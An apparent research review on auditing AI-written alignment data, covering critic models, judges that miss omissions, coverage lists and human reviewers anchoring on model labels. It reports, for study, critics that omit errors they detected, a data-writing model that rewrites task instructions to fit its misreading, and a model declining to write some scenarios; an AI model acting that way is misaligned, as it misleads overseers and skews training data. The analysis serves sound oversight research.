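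Contractors can rank critiques of code much more easily when they already know about a bug in it, because they can start by checking which critiques mention that bug. With unaltered code, they have to check obscure claims, may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed, and may favor the better-written critique. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious bug. Contractors agreed with one another more often when the bug was known, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

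Later methods have replaced some of this human work. In *SPC* (2025), a model plants errors in solutions to reasoning problems and a critic trains against it. An altered step counts as wrong if another model reaches the right answer at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic when its critique leads to a better answer, and *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic first to detect errors and then to give useful suggestions. These methods work well where an answer key exists, as in mathematics. Without one, as with an answer about a wedding forecast, a developer would need people or another model to decide whether the revised answer was better.

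### More bugs found and more false alarms

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring bugs that contractors had reported in ChatGPT's code. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons. (OpenAI's summary also gives a 63 percent figure, but that one compares CriticGPT with ordinary ChatGPT.) On planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques more than 80 percent of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers did.

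Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, but also to unfamiliarity with particular code libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. Better reviewers might well have beaten CriticGPT, but OpenAI was using these reviewers' judgments to train ChatGPT.

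CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Some contractors therefore edited its critiques, deleting comments they disagreed with and occasionally adding their own. These teams found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though they still raised more false alarms than people working without it.

A developer can adjust this trade-off. CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer, and a search procedure picked the one with the highest total of predicted ranking and a bonus for each passage quoted. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would give the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

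Critics can catch errors that a judge from the same model family misses. The team also trained judges to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest judge was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time.

Critics did not help significantly on hard competition problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions without running code. The team sampled ChatGPT many times to get these solutions but sampled only one critique of each, and suspects this imbalance was the reason. A pipeline that generates 32 answers and keeps the best-scoring one could have the same problem if it samples only one critique.

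### The test on "flawless" training answers

One OpenAI experiment comes especially close to checking alignment data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the answers weren't code, so the critic was working outside its training area. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

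The 24 percent is a share of the "flawless" answers that the critic flagged, while the 6 percent comes from answers that nobody had selected this way, so the figures don't show that the critic quadrupled the number of flaws people found. The paper doesn't report what share of the answers the critic flagged. If it flagged a quarter, the confirmed problems would amount to 0.24 × 0.25, or 6 percent of the whole set, the same share that a second contractor found unaided. The critic would then have saved people from reading three-quarters of the answers without increasing the number of flaws found. If it flagged half, the confirmed problems would amount to 12 percent, twice what the second contractor found.

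Reviewers also saw the critique, which may have raised the 24 percent by helping them see flaws they would have missed or by persuading them to accept complaints they would otherwise have dismissed. A better experiment would also have people review the flagged answers without the critiques. Comparing that result with the 6 percent would show how well the critic selects bad answers, and comparing it with the 24 percent would show the effect of reading the critique. Experts would still have to decide how much of that effect was persuasion.

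Even so, the test is encouraging, because a critic trained mostly on planted bugs in code helped people find problems in ordinary answers that had already passed human review. But reviewers also had to read the other 76 percent of flagged answers, in which they did not confirm a substantial problem.

### What a false alarm costs

OpenAI later built a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, since people stop using a noisy reviewer. They describe the value of a comment as

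*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour of later work, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The comment is then worth making if its chance of being correct is above about 15 percent. If a comment on a typo would save only six minutes, its chance of being correct would have to be above 91 percent.

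Trębacz and colleagues think over-sensitivity is acceptable in a check used during training, because no human has to read each alarm. But they warn that a model trained to satisfy such a check may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs". Under the rule "say how sure you are", those outputs would contain more needless caveats.

Some comments on alignment data are far more useful than others. Catching a stray slip in one of 50,000 conversations does little good, but the first comment to expose the habitual caution could lead the developer to fix 48,000 conversations. A developer would therefore do better to group similar comments and have a person check a few from each group than to work through them all in order.

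Paying someone to read a critic's output usually costs much more than running the critic. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors at about 4 cents per error, while a commercial tool, Refine.ink, caught 57 at about $8.77 per error. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. At two minutes per comment, a person would need an hour and 42 minutes to check one paper's review, which cost 30 cents. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and some comments that didn't match a planted error may have been about real flaws in the original papers.

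Training can make critics more expensive. In *RefCritic*, one critic's average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during training. At the 2024 GPT-4 Turbo price of $30 per million output tokens, that growth would raise the cost of writing critiques for 50,000 conversations from $750 to $5,250.

### Critiquing one's own work or another model's

A model may miss an error because it is in the middle of writing the text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models corrected errors in their own output and the errors presented as coming from outside. By its measure, the shortfall on their own output averaged 64.5 percent, and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted more corrections, so the models often had the ability but didn't use it. A new instance that reviews a finished conversation receives it as outside text,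 so a pipeline can probably avoid much of this problem without changing model families.

A model may still have difficulty reviewing its own finished work. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people with graduate degrees mark naturally occurring errors in long solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36 percent lower when it critiqued its own solutions than when it critiqued other models'. This could be because it has the same misunderstandings when it critiques as when it solves, although its errors may also have been harder to spot. The best critic's *F1*, a score that combines recall with the share of reported errors that are real, was only 40.8 percent.

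Tang, Li and colleagues measured a critique by whether the critic's corrected answer was right, so critiques that spoiled correct answers counted against the critic. Their benchmark, *RealCritic* (2025), covers eight sets of reasoning problems. When six models critiqued their own answers, five became less accurate on average, by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points, while OpenAI's o1-mini gained 3.3. The models also critiqued a mixture of other models' answers, about half of them correct, and raised the share of correct answers to between 55 and 66 percent. These gains were larger than in self-critique, but the mixture also contained more errors to fix. Four of the six models would have been more accurate solving the problems themselves.

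Critics from different model families can find different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, such as code and documents. A strong reviewer from another family and a new instance of the model that wrote the work had F1 scores that weren't significantly different, but both reviewers found only 41 percent of the errors that at least one of them found. One review from each found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the model that wrote the work. Two reviews by the strong outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its being in a different family.

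The wrong reviewer can make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs written by OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5. It fixed 26 that had failed their tests and broke 5 that had passed. When the roles were reversed, Codex fixed 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13. The difference between the two arrangements wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but Codex's reviews left Claude's programs significantly worse than no review. A developer can avoid this damage by having the critic only report problems and leaving the changes to someone else.

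### Which flaws critics find

Critics do best on errors that are confined to one place and can be checked by calculation. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of four types in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The table shows the share of these errors that three strong systems found when given long, detailed instructions. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs, and Skepthical is the team's own system, which must run calculations and read the papers an article cites.

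| System | Field | Numbers | Mathematics | Citations | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 80% | 76% | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 91% | 91% | 58% | 84% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 91% | 71% | 27% | 56% |
| Claude Code | Machine learning | 87% | 71% | 60% | 76% |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 80% | 74% | 47% | 82% |
| Skepthical | Machine learning | 91% | 78% | 53% | 84% |

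On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 29 percent of all errors when told only to write a referee report and 61 percent with the long instructions, which led it to write and run programs to check the figures. For most systems, under 10 percent of comments on the unaltered papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false more often, at 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked those complaints, so these two rates are less independent than the other results.

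Critics find fewer errors when they have to connect different parts of a text. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted 713 errors that each undermined a paper's main claims, and the best model, GPT-5, identified 39.1 percent of them with ten guesses per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) trained a small model to investigate papers step by step. It found 27 percent of planted errors in findings, results and conclusions, compared with 21 percent for the best of the much larger systems without this training. Some of the errors it left out of its final review appeared in its working notes. Saunders and colleagues suspected a similar gap in 2022 between the flaws a model can detect and those it reports.

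Keeping track of the whole text helps critics find some kinds of error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a reviewer that kept a running summary of each paper had a detection rate 10 to 18 percentage points higher than a single request to a model for errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. Its rate was barely higher for errors in mathematical symbols, which a critic can often detect without the summary.

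Whether a critic catches errors that require specialist knowledge depends on what it knows or can look up. In the table, reading the cited papers gave Skepthical a large lead on astrophysics citations but none in machine learning, perhaps because the other models already knew that literature. A critic that knows too little can also introduce errors. On specialist science questions in *RealCritic*, critics often changed other models' correct answers to wrong ones.

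None of these tests measures whether an answer is suitably honest or cautious. The closest evidence is about misunderstood requests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them correct and half built on a wrong assumption about the request. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong pieces, while three strict reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. No model scored above 0.15 on recall minus false-alarm rate, where guessing scores 0 and perfect review scores 1. A strict reviewer is therefore not necessarily safer, because strictness here mostly meant rejecting more code.

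These reviewers might have done better if they could have asked what the user wanted. Critics of alignment data often have the same problem, because they work from a short rule and can't ask the person who wrote it.

Using several critics raises recall, because only one of them has to find a flaw. In Litvak's experiment, all the systems together found 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best one, GPT-5.5, found 71. The eleven systems on his main list made 3,641 comments, many of them presumably duplicates. The other ten systems therefore found 22 planted errors that GPT-5.5 missed and added 3,129 comments, or about 142 for each additional error.

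The eleven systems also share a blind spot. All of them missed the same seven planted errors, each an omission where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. If the systems' misses were independent, all eleven would miss only about one planted error in 6,500.

### What planted errors cannot show

Planted errors differ from natural ones, and a critic can learn the difference. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. *World Models in Words* (2026) trained a model to tell valid descriptions of physical events from invalid ones. The model was right 79 percent of the time on new kinds of planted error and 71 percent of the time on errors a model had made naturally. Planting errors that resemble natural ones may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction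 In Language Models* (2025) based its planted errors on the mistakes small models tended to make in multiplication and sudoku, but training on them didn't teach the models to correct themselves.

Collections of natural errors are also limited, because they contain only flaws that somebody has already found. Trębacz and colleagues measured their reviewer's recall on known problems in OpenAI's code. Recall was consistently higher for code written by people than for code written by Codex, which has the same underlying model as the reviewer. They could not measure recall on problems that both people and the reviewer had missed.

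A shared misreading is harder still to test, because the person planting errors has to know what counts as one. If that person also thinks "say how sure you are" requires a caution on every answer, they would plant an error by removing the caution, and would reward the critic for reporting the 1,400 plain answers that the developer wanted. The critic could reach perfect recall on this test while objecting to exactly those conversations that were correct.

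Researchers who know the correct reading of a phrase can plant a misreading in the model that writes the data. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small model to read "at most *n*" as "fewer than *n*". The model then wrote counting tasks, along with programs whose output served as the answer key. In the first round of one run, the key repeated the misreading in all 431 "at most" tasks that the team could check. The programs themselves contained the misreading, although running them made the answers look objective. An answer key from the original model, which didn't have the misreading, was correct for about nine in ten of the tasks the team checked.

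Even that outside key could fail when the writer changed the task. When Chauhan and colleagues asked the model for a kind of task it hadn't been writing, it sometimes altered the instructions instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". Those instructions make "fewer than *n*" the correct reading, so an outside model that follows them will give the same answer as the misreading. A model writing alignment data could do something similar, since it often writes the user's message too. If that message asks for a warning about any possible mistake, the caution becomes appropriate, and even a critic that applies the rule correctly would have no grounds to flag it.

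## Deletion experiments: why item-by-item judging misses what is absent

The seven planted errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's experiment were all deletions. Larger experiments also show that models notice added or altered text much more reliably than missing text. Alignment data can have gaps within a single conversation or across the whole set.

### Lines missing from a text

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to code. A short program could solve this task perfectly by comparing the two texts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 of 71.2 percent, and no model scored above 40 percent on the code changes.

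The team also tested three of the models on finding inserted lines, which came from the Harry Potter books. The models scored about 99.5 percent on the poems and at least 86 percent on the code. On deletions, they scored 30 to 74 percent on the poems and 29 to 36 percent on the code. Some of this difference may be due to the choice of insertions, since a line from a novel is easy to spot in a computer program.

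When Fu and colleagues marked each gap with a "missing line" placeholder, the three models' average F1 rose from 47.5 to 65.8 percent. They suggest that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on other tokens in the text as it processes each one. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves no tokens to attend to. The placeholder result fits this hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because placeholders also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader.

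Letting models reason before answering improved their scores by only 7.9 percent and used about 8,000 extra tokens per document. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for alignment data, where an answer is more likely to lack one sentence than a tenth of its text. Judging such data is also harder because the judge has no complete version of the answer to compare with.

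### Medical notes with one fact missing

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a task closer to judging alignment data. An AI scribe writes up a medical consultation, and a judge compares the note with the transcript. The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in the other 202 it was something added or altered. All 98 doctors' notes that the team audited differed from their transcripts in important ways, so the team made the complete versions by listing the facts in each transcript and repairing the notes to match.

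The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to judge once or combine the results of eight judgments. The team measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below the complete version, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

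In practice, a judge sees one note without the other version for comparison. The design that best distinguished omissions in pairs flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The best yes-or-no design flagged 42.3 percent of notes with an omission, but also 32.1 percent of complete notes.

Rewording the instructions helped little. One judge's prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line lowered the judge's paired score on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505, and telling the judge to report omissions raised it only to 0.556. Asking eight times instead of once added about 0.04 on average. An automated search for better prompts produced no gain on notes not used in the search.

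Switching from the main judge, a GPT model, to a Gemini model didn't remove the problem either. When Fox and colleagues ran two of the designs with Gemini, it scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One Gemini design flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions while flagging few complete ones, which no GPT design managed. But Gemini reasoned before answering and GPT did not, so the improvement may not come from the change of model family.

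Larger judges are not reliably better at noticing missing steps. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges read worked solutions, some with a required step deleted, and judged whether the answer followed. They passed 78 to 99 percent of the solutions with a deleted step, and the largest judge passed 95.3 percent. This can be reasonable, since a reader can often infer the missing step. But a judge that checks only whether an answer agrees with the specification may be similarly lenient, because an incomplete answer can agree with every rule it addresses.

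### Checking a list of facts

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a specific one, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The judge then had something definite to look for.

They tested two ways of asking such questions. The first is a pipeline of several model calls. One call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another removes weak entries and grades the importance of the rest. The judge then decides whether each fact is present in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second is a single call whose prompt tells the judge to list the facts and then check each one. An automated search produced this prompt, which worked well only when the judge had room to reason. The first two columns of figures show paired scores, and the last two show the shares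 of individual notes flagged.

| Method | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, added or altered | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring design | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no design | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note and identifies the missing fact, while the single call costs about $0.046 and returns only a score. If 5,000 of 50,000 conversations had an omission and these rates applied, the pipeline would flag 1,230 of them and wrongly flag 1,215 sound conversations, for $22,500. The single call would flag 1,845 of them and wrongly flag 2,790 sound conversations, for $2,300. A developer who wanted to repair the flawed conversations might still prefer the pipeline, because with the single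 call someone has to find the omission in each flagged conversation.

The rates probably wouldn't carry over, though. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4 percent of those with no confirmed error. The single call flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent, respectively. With a cut-off reset for these notes, the single call caught 32.2 percent of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent. A developer would likewise need a sample of its own data to set a cut-off.

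The fact list accounts for only part of the gain. On a smaller set of notes held back for testing, the team gave an ordinary judge a fact list but still asked for one overall score. Its paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634, while a pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. Averaging those verdicts loses much of their value, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes covered an average of 95.3 percent of the listed facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9 percent. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off caught 7.6 percent of the omissions, while flagging notes with any critical fact absent caught 20.6 percent. The 0-to-10 scores that many pipelines give for agreement with a constitution could hide omissions in the same way.

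Checking facts also has weaknesses. In 57 pairs, the team removed a fact's main statement but left a restatement elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single call flagged four. The pipeline also does poorly on added or altered content, because inventing a symptom doesn't remove any listed fact. It would need an ordinary judge alongside it.

For the rule "say how sure you are", there is no transcript, so the list has to come from the rule and the user's question. A judge that looks for a caution would pass the answer about the wedding weather. If it had to quote the words that say how likely rain is, it would find none. The model that wrote the data shouldn't write the list, because its list might require only a caution.

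### Physicians and commercial interests

People may not have the same difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they found only a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues did not run such a test, and they treat the comparison as only indicative because the task was different. Still, it suggests that a human reviewer helps more with omissions than with errors a judge already finds.

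The team designed the pipeline and works at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. The physician who sided with the pipeline in all ten disputed cases was also an author. An outside clinician checked the scale for grading importance, but not the judges' output. The test could also favor the pipeline, because the team built the test by first listing facts from the transcript, and the pipeline starts the same way.

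The commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the size of the improvement. It matters less for the finding that judges miss omissions, because Fu and colleagues, who work at universities, found the same. Fox and colleagues also report that the cheaper single call caught more omissions than their own pipeline, and they released their prompts and benchmark judgments for others to check.

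### How filtering changes a whole data set

Even a judge that caught every omission within a conversation would miss a kind of conversation that is absent from the set. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of the data that belongs to type *x*, and *a*(*x*) the share of that type that the filter accepts. After filtering, the type's share is

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*a*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*y*)*a*(*y*),

where the sum covers all types *y*. The denominator is the same for every type, so *p*′(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*)*a*(*x*).

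Suppose 2 percent of the 50,000 conversations are of one type, and the filter accepts 40 percent of these and 90 percent of the rest. It keeps 400 of the 1,000 of that type and 44,100 of the other 49,000, so the type's share falls from 2 percent to 0.9 percent (400 of 44,500). If a model trained on these data reproduced the new shares when it wrote the next set, the same filter would reduce the type to 0.4 percent in the second round and below 0.2 percent in the third.

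A low acceptance rate can be justified when the situations are harder to write well, but it can also reflect the judge's preferences. Refusals also filter the data. If a model declines to write scenarios about a topic, as Claude Opus 5 sometimes did for Lowet and Kurzeja, that topic drops out before any judge sees the data.

A developer who knows the acceptance rates can compensate by generating more of the rare type. In the example, raising its share to about 4.4 percent before filtering would leave 2 percent afterward. But this doesn't help if nobody realizes that the type should be in the data. If *p*(*x*) is 0, *p*′(*x*) is 0 for any filter, because a judge from another family, a panel or a critic that triggers rejections can only change *a*(*x*).

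In the running example, no user insists that a leap year has 365 days, so the assistant never has to stick to 366. Replacing a judge that shares the writer's misreading would bring back the 1,400 plain answers, but it could not add conversations in which a user objects. The trained model would have to handle objections with whatever habits it already had.

### Counting what a data set covers

One remedy is a *coverage list* of the situations the data should include. Someone writes it from the specification before looking at any data, because a person who has just read a thousand conversations may list only the situations those conversations contain. Fox and colleagues withhold the note from the first stage of their pipeline for the same reason.

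For "say how sure you are", the list might combine three kinds of question with two ways a user might respond. The developer then counts the conversations in each combination, or cell.

| Question | User accepts the answer | User objects to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 35,000 | 0 |
| Open, with some evidence | 15,000 | 0 |
| Nobody knows | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six cells are empty, and reviewing conversations one at a time would not have revealed this. The developer can ask the writer for conversations to fill them, then count again after filtering in case the filter has removed most of the new ones.

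*Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method at Microsoft by deleting topics from three data sets, which covered medical questions, summaries of laws and programming tasks. The team first set goals for each data set, such as expertise in cardiology, and GPT-4 models scored each item from 0 to 1 on how well it supported each goal. The team then used keywords to remove the items on one topic and recalculated each goal's average score. In all six tests, the score for the goal that matched the deleted topic fell the most, by an average of 25.6 percent compared with 2.1 percent for the other goals.

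Those percentages make the gaps look easier to detect than they would be in practice. Removing the cardiology questions lowered the average cardiology score only from 0.068 to 0.050. A developer who saw 0.050 without the earlier figure couldn't have known that the topic was missing. The average started low because most medical questions have nothing to do with the heart, and it didn't fall to zero because the remaining questions still earned a little credit. A count of questions clearly about the heart would have shown the loss more plainly.

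Counting is also cheaper. The Microsoft method needs one model call for each pair of item and goal, so 50,000 conversations and 20 goals would take a million calls, while assigning each conversation to a single cell takes 50,000. At the 2024 GPT-4 Turbo prices and conversation lengths used earlier for panels, that is about $975 instead of $19,500. But labeling errors can hide an empty cell. If a model wrongly puts 0.5 percent of the conversations in an empty cell, the developer sees 250 there, so a person should read a few conversations from every cell with a low count.

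Other teams build coverage into the generation step. *CircuitSynth* (2026) uses "coverage collapse" for generators' tendency to produce too many examples of common patterns. It describes an earlier method, TreeSynth (Wang and colleagues, 2025), that divides the possible data into a tree of categories and generates examples for each branch. This works less well when an example, such as a medical conversation in which the user objects, belongs to several categories. For *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), a medical project, a model wrote new data to fill gaps the team had identified. Four physicians with experience on several continents approved the prompts and audited a sample. Such audits seem to be less common than new ways to generate data, and *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) concludes that researchers have relatively neglected auditing synthetic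 data.

### When the list has the same gap

A coverage list can only reveal gaps its author thought of. If the author believes the rule is about adding cautions, the list may have cells for medical, legal and financial cautions but none for a user who disputes a settled fact. The data could then fill every cell and still lack what the developer wanted.

The Microsoft experiment doesn't answer this objection, because the team deleted only topics that matched a listed goal and so couldn't detect a goal missing from the list. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that the clear difference between targeted and untargeted goals indirectly supports their lists, but that difference only suggests that the listed goals are distinct from one another.

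A model that writes the list will probably leave things out. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time, but 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit. When models reviewed such lists, they noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In one comparison that subtracted false alarms on correct lists, the detection rates were 30 percent for extra items and 9 percent for missing ones. Another model asked whether a coverage list is complete is therefore likely to overlook what is missing, just as it is when asked whether a note is complete.

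The models in these tests answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason, the gap closed on the word lists. The models were also nearly perfect (F1 about 0.99) when they wrote the rule as a short program that picked the words. A developer could have people or a model name the features that matter, such as how settled the question is and whether the user objects, and then have a program produce every combination. No combination of those features would be missing, although somebody would still have to think of each feature.

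Listing also seems to work well when a source text states what belongs on the list. Fox and colleagues wrote a set of consultations and had a model extract facts from them. Counting only the extractions that passed the team's checks, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed. By analogy, a list drawn clause by clause from a specification should cover most of what the text says outright, but it is more likely to miss situations that the text only implies.

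A human author can leave gaps too. For *IatroBench* (2026), Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 medical scenarios, a general scoring guide for harmful omissions, and a list of six to eight critical actions for each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a structured procedure that checked for these actions, while Gemini 3 Flash applied the general guide. Of the 551 responses in which Claude found a harmful omission, Gemini found none in 477 (86.6 percent). Two physicians who used the general guide agreed with Gemini about as closely as they agreed with each other, or more closely.

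Gringras concludes that the gap is in the guide, which is lenient toward a refusal that directs the patient to other help, so any judge or physician who applied it would be just as lenient. Claude may instead have been too strict, which would also fit the physicians' agreement with Gemini. But if Gringras is right, his lists of specific actions caught what his general guide missed. In that case, a developer's coverage list should name concrete situations, such as "the user insists that a leap year has 365 days", and not just broad headings such as "honesty".

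Two people can also write lists separately, and the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many situations both have missed. If the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ situations and share *m*, a standard estimate of the total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. With 30 and 24 situations and 18 in common, the estimate is 40. The two lists together contain 36, which suggests that about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the two people miss situations independently. If they read the rule in similar ways, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

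Real messages from users can reveal situations that neither person considered. The developer tries to place each of a few hundred messages in a cell, and any message that fits nowhere points to a gap in the list. Both people and models are more reliable at judging whether a message fits a cell than at noticing that a cell is missing. This method works only for situations that users have already brought up, so someone still has to think of rare cases and of uses that the developer doesn't offer yet.

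## Experiments with human reviewers: anchoring on model-written labels and rationales

Most of the checks described so far end with a person reading material such as a conversation that a panel disputes or a critic's comment. That person often sees the model's verdict before forming their own. *Anchoring* is the shift of a reviewer's judgment toward a suggestion seen beforehand. If it is strong, a human audit partly repeats the verdict it is supposed to check.

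### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect in a preregistered experiment, fixing their hypotheses and methods before they collected data. They hired 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main data set was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "not wanting to get the virus".

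One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's suggested labels in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or labels already highlighted on the answer form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree. Each range covers the three forms of suggestion.

| Annotators who had to apply the label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
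|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Reviewers agreed unanimously most often when the labels were already highlighted. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI did not obviously protect against anchoring, since the overlap was above 80 percent in every form.

The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured performance, although its labels stayed the same. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it supplied the suggestions. The annotators' findings changed as well. They found four excerpts in which somebody based a vaccine decision on data when they worked without help, and 19 when they could see GPT-4's list.

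GPT-4's suggestions didn't save annotators any time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unassisted group.

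Schroeder and colleagues point out that they deliberately chose an ambiguous task and that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence. People who know the subject well might be harder to influence. But deciding whether an answer is suitably cautious is also ambiguous, and a developer who wants thousands of conversations reviewed may well hire people who did not help write the specification.

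### Why reviewers' agreement can mislead

A developer who audits a judge usually measures how often reviewers agree with the judge and with one another. Anchoring can raise both figures while the review gets worse.

Suppose the judge in the running example has given 9 out of 10 to the leap-year answers with a needless caution. Two reviewers who work alone would each reject 60 percent of these answers, so they would agree with each other on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. Now suppose seeing the 9 makes each reviewer accept the answer without further thought three-quarters of the time. Each then rejects only 15 percent, and they agree with each other on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5 percent. Their agreement with the judge rises from 40 to 85 percent. To the developer, the reviewers look consistent and the judge looks accurate, but the reviewers are catching only a quarter of the flaws they would have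 caught alone.

In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, an education research paper, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) warn, for a related reason, against treating agreement as proof of quality. Annotators can agree perfectly because they all share a misconception. Showing them a verdict can create such a shared misconception.

A second model might not have exposed the problem in the New York experiment. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, better than either matched the unassisted majority. The two models may have applied the labels similarly to each other but differently from most people, or the crowdworkers may have been less consistent than the models.

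### Anchoring or justified deference

The second possibility matters because people should sometimes change their minds when a model disagrees with them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) compared human annotators' labels with an expert's later decisions on the disputed texts in a set of more than 10,000. The annotators were rarely wrong when they applied a label, but for most labels they had missed many of the cases, often about half. A language model had found some of the missed cases. The disputed texts probably contained more human mistakes than a random sample would, so this comparison exaggerates how much people miss. Still, some of the extra labels in the New York experiment may have been correct ones that tired annotators would otherwise have overlooked.

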